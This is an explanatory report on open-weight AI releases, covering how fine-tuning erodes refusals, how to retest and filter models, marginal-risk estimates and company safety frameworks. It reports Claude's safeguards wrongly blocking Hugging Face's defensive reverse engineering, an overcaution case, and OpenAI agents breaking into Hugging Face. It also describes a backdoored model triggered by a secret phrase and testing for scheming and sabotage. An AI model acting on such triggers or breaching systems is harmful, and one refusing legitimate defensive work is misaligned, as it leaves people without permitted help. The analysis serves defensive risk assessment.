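*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, which adds a check to LoRA fine-tuning. SafeLoRA subtracts the model's weights before safety training from those of the finished model to estimate which directions of change are associated with safety. If a LoRA update points too far away from those directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along them. It needs no extra training data, but it needs the weights from before safety training, which some developers don't publish.

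*RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes another method, which tries to preserve the internal patterns behind refusals. In its own tests on mathematics data, it preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA. Any such method may still fail with enough training, though. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* found that four existing defences delayed the loss of refusals but couldn't stop it as training continued.

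A company can also repair refusals after fine-tuning, and this may work better. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring the success rate of harmful requests back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals. The models mostly kept their general ability, although one Llama version lost about 11 percentage points on a test of yes-or-no questions. The study covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may need more safety examples.

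*SafeTune* (2026) provides software for finding and repairing the damage that fine-tuning can do to a model's safeguards. It is meant for the company that did the fine-tuning, which is best placed to measure what changed. It is still unknown whether the repairs last through further fine-tuning, so the company needs to test the model again after each round.

### Testing the version people will use

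The most useful precaution is to repeat the safety tests after every change to the model. Accidental losses of safeguards are often large enough for a modest test to detect. In Qi and colleagues' Alpaca experiment, for example, the number of answers to the 330 requests that received the worst grade rose from about 18 to about 105.

A company should test the model in the form that customers will use, including its final compression settings, standing instructions and screening model. Testing the fine-tuned model at full precision and compressing it afterwards means that the company has tested a different model from the one customers will use. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also retest after material changes to training data, tools or the way they release a model.

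A single test may still mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, argues that reliable estimates require several rounds of fine-tuning and testing under various settings. That is a lot of work for a small company, but it could at least test its finished model several times with the settings its customers can choose.

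Companies often have to decide whether to deploy a model without knowing much about what earlier developers did to it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes the choice between deploying, blocking and patching a fine-tuned model when the supplier's account of its training is incomplete. Comparing the fine-tuned model's refusals with those of the original model helps because the comparison doesn't depend on the supplier's account.

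These tests are meant to find accidental changes, and they can miss harmful behavior that someone has deliberately hidden by training a model to show it only when a request contains a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues built such a model, and it gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it. A company has no reason to do this when it fine-tunes its own model, but it could download a model that someone else has trained this way.

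### Safe defaults and screening models

Default settings are especially effective against accidents, because people who never meant to disable a safeguard usually have no reason to change the setting that keeps it on. Qi and colleagues suggest that open-source training software could mix safety examples into the training data by default. Similarly, software that runs models could by default limit KV cache compression to levels at which the model has passed its safety tests.

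Defaults can also keep use restrictions attached to models. Xu and colleagues simulated rules for filling in missing licenses on Hugging Face. Having models inherit their parents' terms didn't increase the depth to which outsiders could trace restrictions until the platform enforced the rule on more than half of the models with missing licenses. Requiring a declaration, with restrictive terms as the default for models whose ancestors had none to inherit, began to help at 25% enforcement. At 75%, it increased the depth from seven steps to about 20 on average, although individual runs varied widely.

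A developer can also release a screening model alongside the main model's weights, ideally packaged so that it runs unless someone turns it off. The UK AI Security Institute notes that some developers already release content filters this way. Like the classifiers around a hosted model, the filter stays the same when someone fine-tunes the main model, so it can still block a harmful answer that the main model no longer refuses to give.

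The filter also has to be small and accurate enough that companies want to keep it. Someone running a small model on a laptop may not have enough memory to run a filter model as well. A business whose filter keeps blocking legitimate requests will eventually switch it off.

### What an easily removed safeguard is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that products built on an open-weight model would give 1,000 dangerous answers a year to people who weren't looking for them, such as wrong medicine doses or instructions for mixing cleaning products that produce a toxic gas. The developer releases the model with a screening model that catches 80% of these answers, and the companies whose products would give 90% of them leave it on. The screening model then prevents 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 720 dangerous answers a year, even though anyone could disable it in a minute.

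If all 1,000 would-be attackers from the earlier example switch off the screening model, it prevents none of their attacks. Some impulsive or unskilled people might give up when the screening model blocks them, but it would have to stop 90% of the attackers to bring the release within the threshold.

The two results differ because accidental harm depends mostly on how the typical copy behaves, while deliberate harm depends on the least protected copy that an attacker can find. If 99% of products kept their filters on instead of 90%, there would be 72 fewer accidents, but attackers would use the remaining 1%.

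Accidental losses of safeguards can also help attackers. If a company unknowingly publishes a fine-tuned model with weakened refusals, attackers have less work to do to remove its remaining safeguards, so preventing such losses reduces deliberate misuse a little. But if the original weights are public, a capable attacker can remove the safeguards anyway.

A good filter might be enough to make a release acceptable if the model's main danger is bad medical advice. If the main danger is help with a biological weapon, preventing 720 accidents a year is a good reason to include the filter with any weights the developer publishes, but not a reason to publish the weights.

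## Comparing a release with what is already available

A developer that can't make its safeguards last may still have a good argument for publishing a model's weights. If people can already download an equally capable model, a new one adds little risk.

In the running example, the model raised each attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%. Suppose instead that all 1,000 would-be attackers already have another model, with its safeguards removed, that gives each of them a 0.56% chance. Even if everyone gets past the new model's safeguards, it adds only 0.04 percentage points to each attacker's chance, or 0.4 successful attacks a year, which is within the threshold of 0.5.

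The argument works without reliable safeguards, but it does need an accurate account of what attackers already have.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

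1. Identify the threat, including who would cause the harm, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm people would cause without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, including by using the models themselves.
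6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In the fourth step, an analyst may find that a model only repeats biological information from Wikipedia, or that spam filters catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong but can't show by itself that open-weight models increase the risk, and it also can't show that the increase is small.

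They also worked through two cases themselves:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individual hackers, small groups and governments | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping software |
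| Existing defences | Layered security, patches, rewards for reporting flaws | Social media platforms can remove images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Open models can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and had already caused documented harm |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Difficult, because the models run on ordinary phones and laptops |
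| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models don't dramatically favor attackers | People will keep misusing models that are already public, even if later ones have strong safeguards |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in the first case and considerable in the second. The first conclusion is now old, and Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks without human guidance. This casts doubt on the assumption that better models won't change the balance between attackers and defenders, but it doesn't show what attackers can do with open weights, because Mythos Preview is a hosted model.

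The result also depends on the baseline, the alternative an analyst compares the release with. In the running example, an open-weight model with a stripped copy in circulation adds 4.5 successful attacks a year compared with having no such model. Hosting the same model would add 0.25, so publishing the weights adds 4.25 compared with hosting. If an equally capable stripped model is already available to everyone, the new one adds no attacks. All three answers are correct, so a developer has to say which comparison it is making and why.

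### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines made its July 2026 decision about Inkling and Inkling-Small mainly by comparing them with other open-weight models. The company acknowledged that neither was among the most capable models in the world. It asked whether publishing their weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed.

The evaluation began with three groups of internal tests. The first tested whether the models could recall dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking and apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including tasks in which the models used tools. The third used text, images and audio in 17 languages and paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar. In all three, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

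Four outside organizations then tested Inkling before release:

| Organization | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Violations of the company's rules for the model's behavior |
| Handshake AI | Conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Weapons-related and hacking abilities |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model could tell that it was being tested |

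These tests and the fine-tuning study described earlier led the company to conclude that releasing Inkling was not likely to add material risk.

This conclusion is relative to existing open-weight models. If those models can help someone build a weapon, a model whose results are "in line with" theirs might do so too. The same comparison would also be more lenient today, because a developer could use a more capable baseline. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights four days before Thinking Machines published its assessment.

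Thinking Machines recognized that matching existing models on dangerous capabilities wasn't enough to justify a release. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or how easy it was to obtain and customize, could make harmful abilities easier to use.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require deep security expertise. It also ran the models on simulated networks. One of these required a 32-step attack across roughly 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human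 expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Hosted model with similar results | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network attack | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

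AISI puts the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the 32-step attack than a hosted model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders. But AISI didn't tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably slightly underestimated their abilities.

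CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. It rated GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old.

A gap in months doesn't show how much more the leading hosted models can do. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3 didn't match them at first. In a joint test by the two governments' institutes, it failed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 browser flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the most capable hosted models did this 20 times on average with their safeguards off. For that kind of attack, K3's availability would have been a weak justification for publishing the weights of a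 leading hosted model.

The lag also helps estimate the effect of publishing such a model. If open-weight developers would have caught up anyway, publication makes the capability freely available 4 to 7 months early. At 4.5 extra successful attacks a year, that adds 1.5 to 2.6 successful attacks, still well above the threshold of 0.5. Defenders would also lose that time to find and fix flaws with hosted models before attackers had equally capable models without safeguards.

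AISI's estimate covers only hacking. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, which suggests it blocked some. SaferAI and CAISI used different questions, so both results could be right.

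A hosted model's refusals affect whether it belongs in the baseline. Opus 4.7 may be more capable than GLM-5.2, but an attacker it refuses gets nothing from it. A developer therefore can't justify publishing weights by pointing to an equally capable hosted model unless attackers can reliably bypass that model's safeguards. Even then, the hosted model's developer may fix the safeguards. GLM-5.2's weights are permanently available, so releasing another model of the same ability would add little to what attackers can already do, however weak its refusals.

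### Equal ability, unequal usefulness

Two models with the same test scores can differ greatly in how many people can use them. Suppose an existing model with its safeguards removed raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%, but only 100 of the 1,000 attackers have the hardware to run it. A developer then publishes an equally capable model that runs on an ordinary laptop. The chance of success for each of the other 900 attackers rises by 0.5 percentage points, which adds 900 × 0.005 = 4.5 successful attacks a year that a comparison of test scores would miss.

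Cost can matter even when two models can do the same tasks. AISI estimated that tasks both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, so real costs may differ, but a difference this large would matter to anyone attacking many targets or making repeated attempts.

An existing model is sometimes more useful to an attacker than a new one. People may already have published copies with the safeguards removed, learned the model's weaknesses and built software around it, while the new model might need expensive hardware and unfamiliar tools. Releasing a model with a slightly higher test score could then add less risk than it seems to. A developer can check this by having testers with an attacker's budget and skills try the same project with both models.

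### When small additions accumulate

Each release becomes part of the next one's baseline. Suppose that five developers each publish a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.04 percentage points over the best model already available, and that none of their safeguards work. With 1,000 attackers, the additions look like this:

| Release | Chance of success | Added attacks a year, compared with the previous release | Added attacks a year, compared with no release |
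|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | | |
| First | 0.14% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.18% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.22% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 0.26% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 0.30% | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Each developer can truthfully say that its model stayed within the threshold of 0.5, even though together they exceed it fourfold. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning when they compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. The steps could also get larger if developers relax their safeguards after a competitor's release, as some company frameworks allow.

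The baseline can change within weeks, and one chosen in June 2026 would have been outdated by the end of the summer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. Kimi K3, whose weights were released on July 27, did better on offensive hacking tasks and set a new high for open-weight models, The Decoder reports. On August 14, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

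One remedy is to compare every release with what was available on a fixed date instead of with the latest model. In the example, the second release would already fail this test. But a sixth model no more capable than the fifth would fail too, even though withholding it would protect nobody.

A cap on the total would avoid this problem. Once the total reached the cap, developers could still publish models that match what is already available, but not more dangerous ones. In the example, the first developer could go ahead, but the others could publish only models no more capable than the first developer's. This would work only if developers in every country observed the cap, because a single release above it would raise the baseline for everyone.

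### What open weights add

Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't settle a release decision alone, because it doesn't weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also can't cover dangers nobody has foreseen.

One argument for releasing open-weight models is that defenders can use them, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. CBS News reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. It then turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls the defence argument overstated, because a hospital can't adapt in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

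Hugging Face urgently needed a model that would do security work without refusing. A hosted model with relaxed safeguards for vetted defenders could have met that need, but only if Hugging Face had arranged access beforehand. Small organizations without a security team are less likely to have arranged such access.

Open weights let researchers study how a model works. They also make results easier to reproduce because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, developers regularly retire hosted models. Some research, such as tracing a model's biases to their source, also requires access to the training data.

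A hospital or bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep its records in-house, and AISI notes that the provider can't change or withdraw the model.

Open weights can also increase competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, a sum that companies building on the published weights didn't have to spend. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will do much to reduce concentration in the chip industry.

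A developer that counts only the additional harm from releasing its model should count benefits the same way. If an equally capable open-weight model already exists, researchers can study it and hospitals can run it, so releasing another adds less benefit. The new model may still be cheaper, work better in a neglected language or give customers a second supplier.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's response

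On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published a letter defending open weights, at a time when some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that 25 companies signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. The total soon passed 70 and was above 270 by August 3, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which has the full text of the letter.

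The signatories argue that open weights let organizations adapt models to their own needs, control their own data and avoid depending on a single provider. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that nobody can easily trace or reverse, but oppose a ban. They say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that more people can find and fix a model's weaknesses when its weights are public. They add that hosted models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

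A few days later, Anthropic published a response by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would do little to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He favored restricting chip sales to China, acting against companies that copy rivals' models on an industrial scale, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

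Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

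Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips that run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones. Their arguments also fit some dangers better than others. The letter's comparison with open-source software works best for hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw can repair it and distribute the fix. It works less well for biological threats, because a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software fix.

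The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants testing before release. Once an open-weight model has caused demonstrated harm, it is too late to change the release, so testing beforehand matters more than it does for a hosted model. Even a good test would leave part of the disagreement unresolved. It can measure how well a model finds software flaws, but the effect of publishing the model also depends on how quickly hospitals and other users install fixes.

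## What company frameworks and laws require

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Under this wording, a company can release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough, so the promise's effect depends on who decides what is adequate and on what evidence. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Lawmakers in the EU and California now rely on these frameworks.

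Three differences between the frameworks matter most for removable safeguards. Some thresholds apply to the model without its safeguards and others to the model with them. Developers require different kinds of proof that the safeguards work. Some of the rules are stricter for open-weight models.

### Rating the model before its safeguards

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company revised in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta usually starts by testing a version of the model that has no safeguards, and gives it one of three ratings:

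| Rating before safeguards | Meaning | What Meta requires |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model couldn't substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | No safeguards specific to those scenarios |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to one | Deployment only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Developing the model further could substantially contribute to one, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate that risk | The same condition for deployment, and further development only if catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels |

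This first rating measures inherent risk. Meta then adds safeguards, tests them, and assesses the residual risk before deciding whether to deploy.

Meta's risk rating for a model depends partly on how it plans to release the model. For hacking, Meta tests a hosted model with extra tools that users might connect to it. If Meta plans to publish the weights or sell a fine-tuning service, it also fine-tunes the model to see how much more dangerous it could become. The same model could therefore be rated moderate if Meta only hosts it and high if Meta publishes the weights.

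The hacking tests begin with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and need not test it further. Otherwise the model's rating is provisionally high until Meta has run harder tests, including attacks on networks with standard defences. For example, completing one of those attacks within ten attempts without setting off an alarm would confirm the high rating.

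Ten attempts may be too few to represent someone with a private copy of the model, who can keep trying as long as they can pay for the computing.

OpenAI also begins with what the model can do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm, including biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws, and the company's *Path to Astra* treats stronger safeguards as a consequence of that rating.

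Rating the model first keeps a developer from mistaking a well-guarded model for a harmless one.

### How strong a safeguard has to be

Meta gives an example of the evidence it would accept for a model rated high. On BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse hazardous biology requests, at least 80% of the model's responses must be refusals or otherwise safe. The minimum is 40% under a typical set of jailbreaks. Meta may require more from a more dangerous model.

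The 80% figure is demanding by current standards, since the best open-weight model in BioTIER's published results scored 47.1%. The 40% figure isn't. It allows up to 60% of responses to be unsafe while the model is under attack. Suppose that an attacker needs ten answers, can ask for each of them three times, and has an independent 60% chance of success each time. His chance of getting all ten is

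(1 − 0.4³)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52, or about 52%.

A model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, so real refusals aren't random in this way. But the calculation shows that a 40% refusal rate might do little to slow down someone patient. That rate would be a weak basis for saying that safeguards had reduced a high risk to a moderate one.

For open weights, Meta also considers attackers who can train the model further. Read literally, this rule means that refusal training can't bring a high-risk open-weight model down to moderate risk, because fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply. Until some safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, Meta could release the weights only of models that still rate moderate or lower after worst-case testing. However, the rule covers only attacks that are "realistic" for the release, and Meta decides which attacks qualify.

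OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for meeting that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, acknowledges that the new version is clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how confident the company has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

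OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the accompanying changes in the company's safety practices to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before outsiders get access. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it will have. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, including monitoring the model, isolating it and training it to behave well. The company relies on different layers at different stages. A safety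 case requires a developer to explain why it thinks its safeguards are adequate, which partly answers the AI Lab Watch objection. It would be a fuller answer if OpenAI committed in advance to a level of confidence.

### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues wrote the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework specifically for open weights. They limited it to models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best available models, so that it doesn't burden the many smaller projects that pose little risk. It covers misuse and accidents. They left out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely.

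The framework takes its thresholds from a companion document by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which defines "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings that call for stronger precautions). To apply them to an open-weight model, a developer considers four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and what oversight there will be.
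- **Threat source:** who might misuse the model, and what else might go wrong with it.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without added safeguards, including after a well-resourced actor has fine-tuned it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb.

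Publishing the weights removes the developer's control over users and gives every type of attacker access to the model at once, so the same capability is more likely to be misused. Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that an open-weight model should cross the threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

They recommend an overall judgment instead of a formula, but the running example shows roughly how much lower the threshold for open-weight models might have to be. With 1,000 attackers and a limit of 0.5 added successes a year, a hosted model whose safeguards 5% of attackers can bypass may raise each of those attackers' chance of success by at most one percentage point (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5). If 90% of attackers can get a copy of an open-weight model without safeguards, the most it may add is about 0.056 points, which is 18 times lower for the same tolerance for harm.

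After assessing the model, the developer places it in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Residual risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for later modified versions, including maliciously fine-tuned ones | Publish the weights, with documentation, basic safety practices and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and the platforms that host the weights take further measures | Release in stages, admit only vetted researchers or approved users, or host the model while evaluating whether to publish its weights |
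| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release until a new evaluation |

Open weights make the biggest difference in the yellow zone. A developer can deploy a hosted model in this zone with identity checks and filters, but has to restrict who gets an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a similar system of tiers, in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe.

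If a developer discovers after publication that its model belongs in the red zone, it can no longer suspend the release. It can only help potential victims defend themselves and ask hosting platforms to act. Because the mistake is so hard to correct, Tse and colleagues want developers to report how uncertain their residual-risk estimates are. The uncertainty is greater for open weights because the estimate depends on whether safety training will survive future fine-tuning, and reviewers have drawn wrong conclusions from the tests used to check this before.

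An evaluation of a hosted model can focus on the one system the developer will run, but the developer of an open-weight model has to consider a range of versions that other people might make. Tests designed for hosted models don't address this problem. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight releases need their own evaluations, citing *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a June 2026 paper by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues.

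One weakness of the framework is its reliance on the resilience of the "receiving society". Tse and colleagues say this resilience may determine whether a capability is acceptable, but published weights reach every society. A country that screens DNA orders and quickly patches its hospitals' software may be able to withstand a release that a poorer country can't. A cautious developer would have to base its decision on the least resilient society.

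They also base the amount of scrutiny on how an open-weight model compares with the best hosted models. A model that exceeds those should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. This saves effort, but because the best hosted models keep improving, a model that needed thorough tests in January might qualify for lighter ones in December without becoming any safer. Tse and colleagues partly address this by recommending periodic reviews of whether small increases in risk have added up.

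### Thresholds that ignore safeguards

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users could easily bypass or fine-tune away almost all the safeguards that existed at the time. A model above such a threshold would be unacceptable however well its developer had trained it to refuse.

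Under the Berkeley approach, developers should also leave a margin of safety, especially before publishing weights. A developer might set its threshold at half the performance of human experts instead of at their level. On ProtocolQA, for example, experts scored 54%, so the threshold would be around 27%. OpenAI reported that its fine-tuned version of gpt-oss scored below the experts on that test, but under this approach that would not have been enough to show that the model was acceptable.

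For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Raman and colleagues set the threshold for intolerable risk at the point where a model becomes substantially more useful than scientific papers, technical manuals and the rest of the internet. A small but measurable improvement should be investigated further but wouldn't count as intolerable. They were concerned that if it did, developers would have a reason to avoid tests sensitive enough to detect very small effects.

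They would draw the line earlier for biological weapons than for hacking because defences against biological weapons take longer. Amodei later made the same point about open weights.

Ignoring safeguards when assessing a model makes sense if anyone can download its weights. It is harder to justify for hosted models, whose defences have improved since the Berkeley paper. Some of these defences have withstood thousands of hours of paid attacks, and a rule that ignored them would keep a useful model from everyone to stop attackers who would mostly have failed. The wider margin of safety is useful in both cases, since even a well-tested classifier can fail, and a hosted model's weights can be stolen.

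The main rules compare as follows:

| Source of the rules | Threshold applies to the model with or without safeguards? | Proof that safeguards work | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Without them at first, then with them before deployment | Refusal tests, including under attack | Assumes attackers who can retrain the model |
| OpenAI | Without them, based on capability | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk; safety cases and staged reviews added in 2026 | Tested gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
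| Concordia AI and Z.AI | Capability without them, then residual risk | For full release, risk must stay acceptable after malicious fine-tuning | Lower capability thresholds and restricted release |
| Berkeley researchers | Some thresholds ignore them | None would be enough above those thresholds | Wider margin of safety |

### When a competitor releases first

In its April 2025 update, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

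The case for such a clause is again the marginal-risk argument. If attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model of similar ability, strict safeguards on a new model would prevent few attacks while blocking biologists' legitimate questions. They might also drive customers to the unprotected model.

The argument fails if the rival's model doesn't stay available to attackers. Suppose two companies, A and B, host equally capable models, and B's safeguards fail. A relaxes its own in response, and then B repairs the fault. A's model is now the less protected one. If 90% of attackers can get past its remaining safeguards, it adds 4.5 successful attacks a year instead of the 0.25 it added before. B could then cite A's model as a reason to relax its own safeguards. To avoid this, A would have to restore its safeguards as soon as B did.

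A could still reverse its decision with a hosted model, but not if it had responded by publishing the weights. Raman and colleagues therefore say that no open-weight release should depend on a comparison with earlier open-weight releases, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy." This rule may be too strict for a model that adds nothing to what people can already download, but it would stop small additions from accumulating over successive releases.

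Competitors' models can affect a rating even if a framework has no explicit clause about them. Meta defines an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task, as a comparison with a group that can use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". As rival models improve, that group will do better and the new model will seem to add less. Meta could avoid this by including a second comparison group without AI. A rival's release shouldn't change which outcomes Meta counts as catastrophic, because Meta counts an outcome only if people couldn't already achieve it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI.

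### How vague the commitments were

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the twelve published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each company on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies lost many points by omitting commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

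Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on whether they contained a commitment, not on how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Stelling and colleagues' findings about wording are more useful for judging safeguards. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development. They tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry.

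They recommend pairing each measure of danger with a measure of protection, so that if a model reaches a certain capability, its safeguards must reach a certain strength. Without such pairs, a company can meet its commitment with almost any safeguard. The company should use risk modeling to show why the required strength is enough, and it should pause if the safeguards fall short.

Meta's 2026 revision addresses some of these criticisms. Its refusal rates of 80% and 40% are the kind of measurable requirement that was missing, although Meta hasn't shown why they would be enough. The revision names the two officials who make deployment decisions, commits Meta to a report on every major release, and protects employees who report violations. It also includes a change log, which Stelling and colleagues had wanted so that outsiders could tell a reasonable update from a weakened promise.

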